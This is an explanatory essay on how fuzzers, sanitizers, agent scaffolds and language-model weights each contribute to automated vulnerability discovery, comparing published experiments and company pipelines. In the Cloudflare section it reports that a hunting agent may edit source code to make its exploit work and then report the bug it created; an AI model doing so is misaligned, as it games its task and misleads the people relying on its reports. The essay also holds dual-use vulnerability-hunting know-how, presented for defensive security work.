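# Where language-model vulnerability discovery comes from: fuzzers, sanitizers, agent scaffolds or model weights

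## What fuzzers, sanitizers, scaffolds and model weights each do

A software vulnerability is a fault in a program that an attacker can exploit. Automatic tools have searched for such faults since the early 1990s, and many newer ones include a large language model, which can read and write source code. Other parts of these systems run the target program on test inputs, detect failures and sort the results. Which part is responsible when such a system finds a vulnerability?

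Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) credits AI with finding 26 vulnerabilities in open-source software, but the discoveries are hard to attribute to the model alone. The model wrote or improved the small test programs through which a conventional fuzzer feeds inputs to a library, and the fuzzer had to run those programs to find the vulnerabilities. One vulnerability had probably existed for two decades in OpenSSL, an encryption library used across much of the internet. Google believes that no existing human-written test program could have exposed it, which is evidence that the model's contribution mattered.

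Finding a vulnerability involves several jobs, and different parts of a system can do each of them. A **fuzzer** is a program that runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for failures. A **sanitizer** is a set of checks compiled into a program that stop it and report an error when it does something forbidden, such as writing outside a buffer (a block of memory set aside for data).

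| Step | Conventional tools | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | A fuzzer tries whatever code it can reach, or steers toward a function that someone names | Reads the code and picks out risky functions |
| Forming a suspicion | Static analysers, which examine code without running it, match known bad patterns; a fuzzer needs no suspicion | Reasons that a particular check is missing |
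| Building an input that reaches the code | A fuzzer alters old inputs and keeps the ones that get further | Writes a script that constructs the input |
| Confirming the failure | A sanitizer stops the program and reports | Can argue that the bug is real, but needs a tool to run the program |
| Removing duplicates | Scripts compare crash reports | Groups reports that share a cause |
| Judging severity | A crude score for the type of error | Weighs what an attacker controls and could gain |

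**Triage** covers the steps in the last two rows and throwing out false reports. Some steps are harder than others. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, wrote that much of security research is finding the right places to look and working out what an attacker can control. Benchmark puzzles leave out most of that work because they always contain a bug and an obvious way in.

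### Coverage-guided fuzzing

*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzzing as running a program on inputs from a range that extends beyond what the program expects. The most familiar modern kind starts from a few **seeds**, usually well-formed sample inputs, such as small images for a graphics library. The fuzzer picks a seed, mutates it (flips a bit, inserts a byte, splices in part of another file) and runs the program. Instructions added by the compiler record which parts of the code ran, which is the input's **coverage**. If the mutated input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer saves it as a new seed. Otherwise it discards the input. The fuzzer then repeats the process.

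Saving inputs that reach new code lets a fuzzer find a crash in steps. The manual for *libFuzzer*, a fuzzer that comes with the LLVM compiler, has a toy program that crashes only on an input beginning "HI!". Three random bytes match those characters on average once in 2^24 tries, or about 16.8 million. But the program compares one character at a time, so an input starting with "H" reaches a new line, and the fuzzer saves it and searches from there for the "I". In the manual's sample log, which begins with no seeds, the last saved input before the crash comes at run 1,832.

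Fuzzers also rely on speed. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) report in *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* that the widely used fuzzer AFL++ runs a program over 3,000 times a second. Language models are much slower, so when they connected one to AFL++, they ran it in the background. The fuzzer uses the model's suggested inputs when available and its own mutations otherwise.

### The fuzzing harness

A library cannot run by itself, so fuzzing one requires a **fuzzing harness**, a small program that feeds the fuzzer's inputs to one part of the target. The fuzzer can reach only the code that the harness calls, directly or indirectly. In libFuzzer, the harness is a single function that receives an array of bytes and passes them to the code under test. LLVM advises keeping the harness fast, narrow and able to handle any input, with a separate one for each file format the library reads.

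For a long time people wrote fuzzing harnesses by hand, and many still do. In August 2023 Google's OSS-Fuzz team, which runs a free fuzzing service for open-source projects, began using language models to draft harnesses and repair those that failed to compile. By late 2024 the models also ran each harness briefly to catch mistakes in it and sorted the crashes from longer runs. Google reported new coverage in 272 projects, including one where coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. In another project, cJSON, a model-written harness found a new bug in a function that already had a human-written harness. Existing harnesses can miss such bugs because running a line once does not test every state the program can be in when it reaches that line.

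### Sanitizers and debuggers

A C program that writes one byte past the end of a buffer may keep running, in which case a fuzzer that only detects crashes misses the bug. The best-known remedy is LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, which adds checks to the program's memory accesses at compile time and stops the program at the first bad one. It reports the kind of error, the line of code and where the program allocated the memory. AddressSanitizer typically halves the program's speed.

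A sanitizer is what Manès and colleagues call a bug **oracle**, an automatic check that decides whether a given run broke a given security rule. According to the LLVM manual, AddressSanitizer gives no false alarms, although a later passage in the same manual notes that one optional feature, overflow detection in containers, can. Missed bugs are a more serious problem here than false alarms. This kind of oracle does not detect logic bugs, in which a program breaks its own rules without crashing.

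A better oracle can raise a model's score without any change to the model. Glazunov and Brand re-ran part of CyberSecEval 2, a Meta benchmark in which a model must produce an input that crashes a small program. They kept the original prompt but compiled the programs with AddressSanitizer. GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on a single try rose from 0.12 to 0.26, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 0.16 to 0.27. These figures come from their corrected run, which removed an accidental easy crash. Presumably some of the models' inputs had already been corrupting memory undetected.

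A **debugger** pauses the program at a chosen line and shows the values of its variables. It is most useful when an input fails to cause a crash, because it can show how far the program got and which comparison kept it from going further.

### The agent loop and the weights

A language model only turns text into more text. To let it use a compiler or a debugger, developers surround it with an **agent scaffold**, the software that holds its prompts, tools, memory and validation steps, and sometimes divides the work among several sub-agents. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how this works in OpenAI's coding agent:

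1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with instructions, a list of available tools and the task.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a request to run a tool, for example a command that lists files.
3. The scaffold runs the tool and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The scaffold sends the longer prompt back to the model, and this repeats until the model stops asking for tools.

Scaffolds for bug hunting give the model the tools a human researcher uses. Project Zero's agent, Naptime, has a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger that runs programs built with AddressSanitizer, and a reporting tool. When the model reports success, a separate controller checks that the program crashed.

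The **model weights**, the numbers learned in training, stay the same through all these rounds. They give the model the abilities it has without outside help, such as following C code, recognising a file format or noticing a missing bounds check. What the model finds out about this particular program exists only in the prompt. Prompts have a maximum length, so the scaffold also decides what to drop or condense when a session gets too long.

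The weights may also contain the answer if the bug was published before training ended. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025) was a US government contest between fully automatic bug-finding systems. Its organisers wrote most of the test bugs by hand for this reason, according to *SoK*, a study of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026). These bugs were still inspired by old public ones, so writing them by hand guards against recall of a specific bug but much less against familiarity with its type.

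Bolin calls the software around the model a "harness", as do many others who write about agents. In the fuzzing literature, a "harness", "fuzz target" or "fuzz driver" is the small program that feeds inputs to a library (Google's post uses all three names). "A better harness found more bugs" can therefore refer to either kind of software. The terms "agent scaffold" and "fuzzing harness" avoid this ambiguity.

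### A worked example: a length field behind a checksum

Suppose a program reads files that begin with a four-byte checksum, followed by a two-byte length and then the data. A checksum is a number computed from the rest of the file so that the reader can detect damage. The program does this:

```
if crc32(length, data) != checksum: reject the file
copy `length` bytes of data into a 64-byte buffer
```

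The bug is on the second line. The program doesn't check the length field, so a file that declares 100 bytes makes it write 36 bytes past the end of the buffer.

A fuzzer starting from a valid file has trouble reaching the overflow, because any change to the length or the data also changes the checksum the file needs. If we treat the stored value as a random guess, it matches with probability 1/2^32, about one in 4.3 billion, and the chance of at least one match in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − 2^−32)^*n*. At 3,000 runs a second, the fuzzer makes 259 million runs a day, so it has about a 6% chance of a match per day and waits 16.6 days on average. If only one mutated file in ten also has a length above 64, the average wait for the overflow is about 166 days. These estimates are optimistic, because CRC-32, the common checksum used here, detects every change confined to 32 consecutive bits, so a mutation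 that touches only the length field never passes the check.

Saving good inputs helps much less here than it did with "HI!", because once the fuzzer has a file that passes, its next change to the length or data makes the checksum wrong again.

Fuzzer designers have ways around this obstacle that don't use a language model. If the program compares four bytes with a fixed value, called a "magic number", the fuzzer can split the comparison into four single-byte comparisons and solve them one at a time, as *ROSA* (2025), a paper on finding backdoors by fuzzing, explains. This is harder with a checksum, because the correct value changes whenever the content does. *WEIZZ* (2019), which presents a fuzzer for binary formats, describes another tool, REDQUEEN, that watches which values the program compares and looks for matching bytes in the input. It can also handle some checksums. The simplest method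 is to build a version of the program with the check turned off. LLVM recommends this and gives the PNG image format as an example. A file that crashes this version then needs a valid checksum before it will work on the ordinary program.

A language model instead starts by reading the source code. The code shows which bytes the checksum covers and that nothing limits the length. The model writes a short Python script that sets the length to 100, adds 100 bytes of data, calls a standard library function to compute the checksum and saves the file. The model doesn't work out the checksum itself and so avoids the risk of a wrong digit, which would make the program reject the file. If the script leaves the length field out of the calculation, the program rejects the file, the scaffold returns that result, a debugger shows the two values that failed to match, and the model corrects the script.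 On the next run AddressSanitizer stops the program at the copy and reports a write past the end of a 64-byte buffer.

So the suspected bug and the plan for the file came from the weights, Python did the arithmetic, and the sanitizer confirmed the bug.

Six of the seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge used models to generate seeds, and Zhang and colleagues note that all six had the model write Python scripts that produce the inputs. *Directed Greybox Fuzzing via Large Language Model* (2025) uses the same approach, with a coverage tool to check the result and a revised prompt for the next attempt.

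Checksums are a fairly easy case because everyone recognises them. *SeedSmith* (Zhu, Gritti et al., 2026) describes a crash in the image library OpenJPEG that occurs only when six conditions on the picture's layout all hold. No standard build flag removes conditions like these. The fuzzer AFLRun reached the right function but did not trigger the crash in 24 hours, because an input that meets all six conditions produces the same coverage as one that only reaches the function. In the paper's own system, one model reads the code and describes what a crash requires, and a cheaper model turns that description into scripts, which it tests against a sanitizer build. On Magma, a benchmark of known bugs, AFL++ crashed the targets about 11.5 times faster with the resulting seeds than with the default ones. In a larger test on 115 bugs, fuzzers given these seeds triggered 16 that AFL++ and AFLRun never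 triggered from the default seeds. The system was told which function to target, so these results don't measure its ability to choose where to look.

Triage follows the first crash. One missing length check can yield thousands of crashing files, and a naive system would report each as a separate discovery. One finalist's system in the AI Cyber Challenge broke down and left more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single bug. Systems usually group duplicates by comparing stack traces (lists of the functions that were running at the moment of the crash) or the sanitizer's descriptions of the error. Two finalists also used models to group crashes that looked different but shared a cause.

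Judging severity is less mechanical. In an example from Google, AddressSanitizer reported that the compression library Snappy had read memory after the program had freed it, and automatically gave the error a "scariness" score of 40. The error was real, but the fuzzing harness had caused it by freeing the data too early, so there was no vulnerability in Snappy to report. A model that read the crash report and the harness code correctly identified the cause.

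## The view that the system around the model does most of the work

In the checksum example, the weights and the software around them each did part of the work. Several security companies believe that the tools and the scaffold usually matter more than the choice of model. Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026) gave this view its best-known slogan, "the moat is the system, not the model". In business, a moat is an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy.

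Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells a system that automatically finds, checks and patches vulnerabilities. He credits it with over 180 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) across more than 30 projects since mid-2025, including 15 in OpenSSL.

Three other companies base their arguments on systems they run themselves. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes how the company, which operates a large web-security network, scans its own code. Google Cloud's *Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review* (2026) covers a tool that Mandiant, Google's incident-response and consulting business, uses on clients' code. Julien Lair's *From AI Agents to RCE* (2026) presents a workflow that the French security firm Quarkslab built for its own researchers. All four companies sell security products or services,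 so they benefit from this view, much as companies that sell models benefit from the opposite one. Cloudflare now offers customers a vulnerability-finding service and cites its internal pipeline when explaining it. The companies' data are still useful, but the comparisons they did not run also matter.

### Why a cheap model might be enough

Fort divides bug hunting into five tasks: scanning a large codebase for functions worth examining, spotting the flaw in a given function, triage, writing a patch and, sometimes, building an exploit. He argues that no single model is best at all of them, and that neither a model's size nor its price predicts its performance well. He calls this a "jagged" frontier. A good system can then compensate for a weaker model by calling it many more times and by building security expertise into the prompts and checks.

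The chance of finding a bug is *c* × *d*, where *c* is the probability that the system examines the file containing the bug and *d* is the probability that the model recognises the bug once it has the file. To use invented numbers, a cheap model that reads every file and recognises a third of the bugs finds 33% of them. An expensive model that recognises 90% but can only afford to read a quarter of the files finds about 23%, unless something steers it toward the files that contain bugs. Repetition also helps the cheap model. If it notices a bug in one run out of three, the probability that it notices the bug at least once in five runs is 1 − (2/3)^5, or about 87%.

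This argument has two weak points. The cheap model may be unable to find some bugs, in which case *d* is zero and more runs won't help. More calls also produce more false reports, which someone has to sort out.

### AISLE's tests on single functions

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, released it only to selected organisations, and showcased vulnerabilities that the model had found. Fort extracted the functions containing two of these bugs and gave them to eight cheap models, most of which have weights that anyone can download. Fort called each model once, with no tools or agent loop.

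One of the bugs, CVE-2026-4747, is a 17-year-old buffer overflow in the network file-sharing code of the FreeBSD operating system. The vulnerable function copies a credential into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it fits. Fort gave the models the function and told them that it handles credentials from the network and that the length field comes from the incoming packet. All eight models reported the overflow. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each word it processes.

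The other bug, which is much harder to see, was a 27-year-old flaw in the code that tracks received network data in OpenBSD, a related operating system. The code doesn't check a lower bound, and numbers near the limit of their range wrap around. Together, these faults make the program write through a null pointer. GPT-OSS-120b, with 5.1 billion active parameters, recovered the whole chain and proposed essentially the fix that OpenBSD adopted. Kimi K2 recovered part of it. The other six models did worse, including Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD bug correctly but labeled this code robust.

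The models also reasoned fluently about whether an attacker could exploit the FreeBSD bug, but none found the method Mythos used to fit its exploit into the available space. Fort accepts that Mythos has a real lead there.

Fort bases his claim that small models sometimes beat large ones on a different test, a short Java program that looks vulnerable but discards the user's input before it can do harm. GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek R1 recognized this, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every GPT-4.1 model missed it. Fort describes the results as close to inverse scaling, with smaller models doing better. The pattern is much less consistent in his full table, where Claude Opus 4.6, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got it right, and GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 4 31B and Codestral, all small or cheap, got it wrong. The test is also a single snippet from a public benchmark, which Fort thinks is almost certainly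 in the training data of large models.

### The patched function

After Fort published these results, Chase Brower pointed out on X that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability when he gave it the *repaired* FreeBSD function. Fort then ran both versions of the function through seven models, three times each in most cases. The models flagged the vulnerable version in all 20 runs. On the repaired version, the correct answer was that the code is safe:

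| Model | Runs that correctly called the repaired code safe |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 1 |

The usual false argument was that a negative length could bypass the new check, but FreeBSD declares that field as unsigned, so it cannot be negative.

This weakens the eight-out-of-eight result. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 gave the same verdict whether or not the bug was there, so their verdicts can't distinguish vulnerable code from safe code. Across all seven models, 13 of 19 runs on safe code raised a false alarm (68%). If one function in 1,000 had a bug like this, scanning 1,000 functions at that rate would produce one true report and about 680 false ones. The rate would presumably be lower on ordinary code, because the safe code in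 this test was a repaired function that still handles an attacker's data and looks suspicious. Fort also suspects that his prompt made the models more likely to report a problem.

Fort took the result as support for his view that a model that raises false alarms this often needs a system around it to catch the errors. He conceded that the models were given the right function, sometimes with a hint such as "consider wraparound behavior", so their scores are an upper bound on what they would do in a fully automatic scan. But he argued that a well-designed scaffold picks out functions and gathers context before it queries the model, as both AISLE's and Anthropic's do. That may be right, but his April tests contained no scaffold, so they could not show that one can do this with a small model.

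### Semgrep's counter-test

Ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos, Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reported a less flattering experiment on the same two bugs, with stronger models and less help. Semgrep sells a static analyser, so it too has an interest in the outcome. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, running each eight times with a plain request to find the vulnerability in the file.

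When the models got the whole file, they almost always failed to report the vulnerable function as their main finding. They succeeded in one of 40 runs on the OpenBSD file and in two GPT-5.4 runs on the FreeBSD file. Opus 4.6 reached the right FreeBSD function in seven of its eight runs, but only after reporting a different bug.

Semgrep then supplied only the vulnerable function. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 found all three components of the bug in one of eight runs and two components in the other seven. GPT-5.4 never found all three, and Gemini missed the bug every time. In at least one run, DeepSeek R1 described the flaw and then concluded that the code was safe.

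Semgrep's summary is that no model found the two bugs without "extremely revealing hints". Its own FreeBSD results are more favourable than that. Given the function alone, all three frontier models made it their main finding in all eight runs, and Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also explained part of the mechanism each time. They fell short of full marks because Semgrep reserved those for answers that named a particular limit in the code or the exact size of the overflow. (Semgrep's text also has DeepSeek R1 failing all eight runs on this function, although its run-by-run table credits the model with the right function in four.)

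Fort and Semgrep differed mainly in how much they told the models. Fort's prompt identified the function and the value an attacker controls. Identifying these is a large part of finding a vulnerability, as Glazunov and Brand's account of security research would predict. Semgrep gave the models a whole file and left them to work this out in one pass, which even the frontier models mostly couldn't do. So the eight-out-of-eight result is evidence that small models can recognise a simple overflow when shown it, but it provides little evidence about whether they can find one themselves.

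Semgrep tested models without a scaffold, though, so its result doesn't count against scaffolds. Semgrep described whole-file prompting as the method of Anthropic's Mythos post, but Anthropic's scaffold also let the model test its ideas by running code. If anything, the failure of strong models with a bare prompt supports Fort's case. Semgrep recommends having conventional tools pick out suspicious spots before a model examines them. But it tested functions it already knew were vulnerable, so its experiment can't show how well such tools would have picked them.

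A third group, Vidoc Security, ran GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in an open-source coding agent called OpenCode. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD bug in all three runs, after failing in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. GPT-5.4 failed in all three. Vidoc's prompts may account for some of the change in Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.4 did no better in the same agent, which is evidence against the view that models are interchangeable.

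### Nano-analyzer and the FreeBSD kernel

AISLE's answer to the complaint about hand-picked functions was a program that has to find them. Stanislav Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes *nano-analyzer*, a scanner of about 1,700 lines of Python that sends every source file in a codebase through three stages:

1. A cheap model writes a security briefing on the file: what it does, where untrusted data enters, which buffers have a fixed size, which values could be empty.
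2. A second call receives the file and the briefing and looks for bugs. Its prompt contains worked examples of common memory errors in C and C++.
3. Further calls review each suspected bug over several rounds and try to refute it. They can search the rest of the codebase for relevant text. A final call acts as arbiter.

The scanner doesn't run the target program, so it uses no sanitizer or fuzzer, and the model never chooses what to examine next. The model gets most of its help from the division into stages and the security knowledge in the prompts. The first stage is meant to write the kind of hint that Fort had written by hand.

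Fort first tried it on the file containing CVE-2026-4747, before and after the repair. Three of the models had also taken the single-function test, so their scores can be set side by side:

| Model | Function alone: found the bug | Function alone: cleared the repair | Nano-analyzer: found the bug | Nano-analyzer: cleared the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
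| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The GPT-OSS-20b results are the strongest evidence that the scaffold helps. Alone, the model could not tell the vulnerable code from the repaired code. In nano-analyzer it mostly could, even though it had to search 1,653 lines. With the scaffold, Qwen3 32B got worse at finding the bug and no better at recognizing that the repaired code was fixed. Fort counted only reports of this particular bug, so a run on the repaired code passed even if it raised false alarms elsewhere in the file.

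In a rough comparison, GPT-5.4 found the same FreeBSD bug in two of eight runs with Semgrep's plain prompt and in three of three with nano-analyzer. If the two set-ups were equally good, all three nano-analyzer runs would be among the five successes by chance about 6% of the time. The scoring also differed, because Semgrep accepted only a model's main finding and nano-analyzer can report several. I think this is weak evidence that the scaffold helped.

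Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel (about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines) with GPT-5.4 Nano, OpenAI's cheapest model. The scan took ten hours. This scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the benchmark runs cost under $100 in total.

Hundreds of suspected bugs survived the automatic triage, and Fort says many were false positives. He ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 using coding assistants, so the last and strictest check relied on a person with stronger tools than the scanner's own model.

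AISLE's post reports less outside confirmation than its headings suggest. Fort lists two confirmed bugs in the file-sharing subsystem where Mythos found its bug. He says Rick Macklem, who maintains that code, confirmed the first, a missing fix from 2017 that Fort associates with Coverity, a conventional static analyser. Fort doesn't quote a separate confirmation of the second, a timing fault that could cause a write outside a buffer. He also reported a memory error that had been in the networking code for about 26 years, with an input that triggers AddressSanitizer. FreeBSD's security team was still investigating it when he wrote, and its severity was undecided. Bug candidates in OpenBSD were at an earlier stage.

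AISLE has since published more serious FreeBSD bugs. One is CVE-2026-42511, a 21-year-old flaw in the program that requests a network address, which AISLE reported on 14 April 2026 and FreeBSD fixed two weeks later. It is a logic flaw, a kind that nano-analyzer's prompts don't target. AISLE also published three buffer overflows, one of them in a network utility that runs with full system privileges, and credits its own source-code reviewer and triage agents with finding and investigating them. These bugs are evidence that the commercial system works, but they provide little evidence about small models, because Fort has written that AISLE uses a range of models, including Anthropic's.

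### Security knowledge stored outside the weights

The companies that run larger systems write their own experts' knowledge of attacks into their scaffolds, alongside the code, and make the model apply it.

Cloudflare began with a file of about 450 lines of instructions that told a coding agent how to audit one repository. Its engineers adjusted the wording until the agent surfaced real bugs. They then gave each phase to a separate agent and stored the results in a database, so that a crash or a full prompt no longer wiped out hours of work. Cloudflare writes that the real value lies in the prompts, which still contain the original attack scenarios and bug classes almost unchanged. The discovery system now has eight stages:

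1. Recon agents map the code and write a threat model, an account of who might attack it and how.
2. Hunter agents each look for one class of attack. They can compile pieces of the program and try to crash them.
3. Ordinary code checks that the files cited in a report exist, and a separate agent then tries to disprove the report.
4. Another stage creates new tasks for parts of the code that the hunters have barely covered.
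5. A mix of code and agents merges reports that share a root cause.
6. A tracing agent follows the bug into other repositories that depend on the faulty code.
7. A feedback stage rewrites queued prompts in light of earlier failures.
8. A script produces the final report.

Some of Cloudflare's rules guard against specific model errors. An agent may edit the source code to make its exploit work and then report the bug it created, so Cloudflare requires a test that runs against the unmodified code. Hunters must also state who the attacker is and which boundary the attack crosses before filing a report. This rules out reports in which the attacker gains only access they already had, such as write access to a database.

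A second system, running on a different model, merges duplicates again and assesses whether an attacker could reach each bug in production. By June 2026 the hunters had produced 20,799 raw candidates, of which about 12,057 passed validation. Findings from another scanner brought the total to 13,841. Removing 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 low-risk or misdirected reports left Cloudflare's engineers with 7,245 findings to act on.

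Cloudflare says that better context from its recon stage cut the share of candidate bugs its validator rejected from 40% to 11%. This is one of the few before-and-after figures that proponents of this view have published for a change to the scaffold. The comparison isn't controlled, because Cloudflare changes its models often and the validator is also a model. The company declines to estimate how many bugs it misses, since nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real codebase.

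In Cloudflare's system, quality rose most when the hunters got a sandbox in which to crash programs. Cloudflare also connected Semgrep's pattern-matching analyser, but the hunters never used it in a month of runs. Although Cloudflare treats models as interchangeable, it hunts with whichever frontier model is currently best for the job. Its practice therefore supports swapping one strong model for another, but not replacing a strong model with a cheap one.

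Mandiant's Agentic Vulnerability Discovery Harness (AVDH), an agent scaffold despite its name, takes the idea of stored expertise further. Explorer agents draft a threat model, which a consultant must approve. Gemini Flash Lite, a light model, then goes through the files in scope and lists where user data enters the program. Other agents gather the scattered code relevant to each entry point. Two specialist agents propose bugs, one by looking for missing permission checks and the other by following untrusted data to dangerous operations. Several validators assess each proposal at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more varied, and a final agent weighs their verdicts.

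Mandiant added written rules to this pipeline because it worried about missed bugs. Its consultants wrote what they knew into prompts, sorted first by type of software and then by language, framework and vulnerability. Language and framework rules apply throughout and tell the agents, for example, how programs built with a given framework usually define their entry points. Vulnerability rules apply at the end and set out how to find, check and rate a particular kind of flaw. A consultant can edit such a rule in an afternoon, whereas changing a model's weights requires more training.

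Google Cloud reports that AVDH found over 100 critical vulnerabilities in two days during an investigation of stolen source code, and that its wider use has led to 12 CVEs. Consultants reproduce each finding before they count it. Google Cloud repeatedly describes the tool as handling "routine vulnerabilities" so that people can concentrate on complex ones.

Quarkslab gives its researchers an even larger role. Its scaffold builds a searchable graph of the target's code, runs fixed analyses over it and passes the results to agents that propose attack routes and write proofs of concept. A researcher checks every important step. Lair says that if a tool decides everything by itself, its user gets only a conclusion and has to redo the work to check it. He also chose not to use a system from the AI Cyber Challenge because those systems are designed for code that already has a fuzzing harness. Quarkslab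 was interested in a part of FreeRDP, an open-source program for controlling another computer remotely, that had none. The workflow found two vulnerabilities there that an attacker could combine to run code on a user's machine.

At Mandiant and Quarkslab, "the system" includes skilled people who approve threat models, direct the search and throw out bad findings. Some of the success these companies attribute to their scaffolds is therefore due to their staff.

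### Ordinary models and the missing comparison

Other work supports the claim that finding real bugs doesn't require a restricted model. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes IronCurtain, an open-source framework whose developer reports using Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weights GLM 5.1 to replicate the frontier findings and discover new vulnerabilities. *Revelio*, a system that uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to propose bugs and Sonnet 4.6 to confirm them, scanned nine projects for about $300. In the paper's subtitle, the scaffold is "as important as" the model, which is a milder claim than Fort's.

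AISLE's own results don't support the stronger claim that the system contributes *more* than the model. Fort ran nano-analyzer on four tasks: finding the Mythos bug, clearing its repair, finding the 26-year-old bug and finding one of AISLE's earlier OpenSSL bugs. With the same scaffold, GPT-5.4 Nano succeeded in 8 of 12 runs, GPT-5.4 Mini in 9 and the full GPT-5.4 in all 12. Fort concludes from the same table that no model is best at everything, yet GPT-5.4 equalled or beat every other model on every task. The samples are tiny, but the differences suggest that the weights matter. He also writes that some of AISLE's OpenSSL bugs were missed by every model he tried, and that this simple scanner would probably miss many of the company's more complex logic bugs. In these cases *d* is close to zero, so extra coverage doesn't help.

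The companies have shown that cheap models can find some real bugs when a scaffold narrows the search and filters the results, and that strong models do badly on at least two hard bugs when given a whole file and a one-line request. To show that the scaffold contributes more than the model, someone would have to weaken each in turn on a fixed set of bugs and count the misses and false reports. Mandiant may be in the best position to do this. It wrote its own vulnerable codebases because models may have memorised public test sets, and it knows every bug it planted. It runs AVDH on these codebases before each major release but has not published the scores.

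## The view that the model does most of the work

Companies that build models, and some independent researchers, argue that a good enough model needs only an isolated container in which to run the target, a short prompt and the tools any programmer has. They say a scaffold that directs the search makes up for skills the model lacks, so it becomes less useful as models improve. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and writes online as antirez, said in April 2026 that the smarter the model, the less the pipeline matters.

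### Reading code without running it

The cleanest way to test the weights is to use the model alone. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) sent source code to OpenAI's o3 with no tools, agent loop or scaffold. Nothing ran the code, so o3 could find a bug only by reading it.

Sean Heelan tested whether o3 could find a bug he had already found by hand in the login code of ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol. The bug was a **use-after-free**, in which a program releases memory and then uses it as though it still held the old data. To find it, a reader has to work out how to trigger the release, see that some paths through the code never replace the released record, and notice that other code can still reach it. Heelan gave o3 the login handler, the functions it calls to a depth of three, and the code that receives requests,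 which came to about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

In 100 runs, o3 found the bug 8 times, reported no bug 66 times and gave a false report 28 times. (These figures add up to 102, and Heelan doesn't explain why.) Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug 3 times and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never did. If o3 and Sonnet 3.7 were equally good, o3 would do at least this much better by chance about 11% of the time, so the gap is weak evidence that o3 is better. A gap as large as the one between o3 and Sonnet 3.5 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

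At an 8% hit rate, a user needs 36 runs for a 95% chance of finding the bug at least once. Those runs would also produce about ten false reports.

Heelan then gave o3 the code for every type of SMB request, about 12,000 lines or 100,000 tokens. It found the login bug in only one of 100 runs. In another run, it reported a use-after-free that Heelan hadn't known about, in the code that logs a user off. SMB allows two connections to share one session, so one connection can log off and release the user's record while the other is still using it. Heelan also realized from the report that his proposed fix for the login bug was inadequate, because it didn't allow for a second connection using the same session. When he reread o3's earlier reports, he found that it had already pointed this out in some of them.

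He puts the ratio of real findings to noise at about 1 to 50. He gives no price, but the first experiment used about 2.7 million input tokens and the second about 10 million. In reply to a reader's comment, he compared models to fuzzers, which can also produce mostly nonsense and still be useful if something can check the results.

The experiment is good evidence that the weights can recognise a subtle bug involving two connections, but weaker evidence that they can search for one. Heelan picked the target, told the model to look for use-after-free bugs and explained who might attack the software. The new bug involved the same record as the one he already knew about. A program could follow his rule for selecting code, so a simple scaffold could have done that part of his work.

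### Opus 4.6 with ordinary tools

By February 2026 the model was doing more of the searching. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic put Claude Opus 4.6 in a virtual machine with current versions of open-source projects. They gave it ordinary utilities, Python, debuggers and fuzzers, but no special instructions for using them and no custom scaffold with advice on finding vulnerabilities. They report finding and validating more than 500 high-severity flaws this way.

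They describe three of these in detail. On GhostScript, which processes PostScript and PDF files, the model first tried fuzzing and then manual analysis, and neither found anything significant. It then read the project's history of changes, found one that had fixed a security problem, and looked for other places that called the same function without the fix. It found one and built a file that crashed the program.

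On OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, fuzzing and manual analysis failed again. The model then searched for C functions that programmers often misuse and found code that joined several strings without making sure they would fit. Existing fuzzers had rarely reached that line because an input must meet many conditions to get there.

These two cases are the strongest evidence in the campaign for the model's importance. The model tried a fuzzer without success, then changed its approach without anyone telling it to. At Cloudflare, by contrast, engineers write the bug classes and attack scenarios into the prompts. If the weights already contain these strategies, a scaffold adds less.

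The third case is CGIF, a library that creates GIF images. Its bug shows why a fuzzer can run every line of a program and still miss a fault. GIF compresses images with LZW, which builds a table of pixel sequences as it goes and writes a short code whenever a sequence comes up again. CGIF assumed that the compressed data would never be larger than the original, which is almost always true. But the table has a fixed size. When it fills up, LZW inserts a "clear" code and starts a new table. With the right image, these extra codes make the output larger than the input, and CGIF writes past the end of its buffer.

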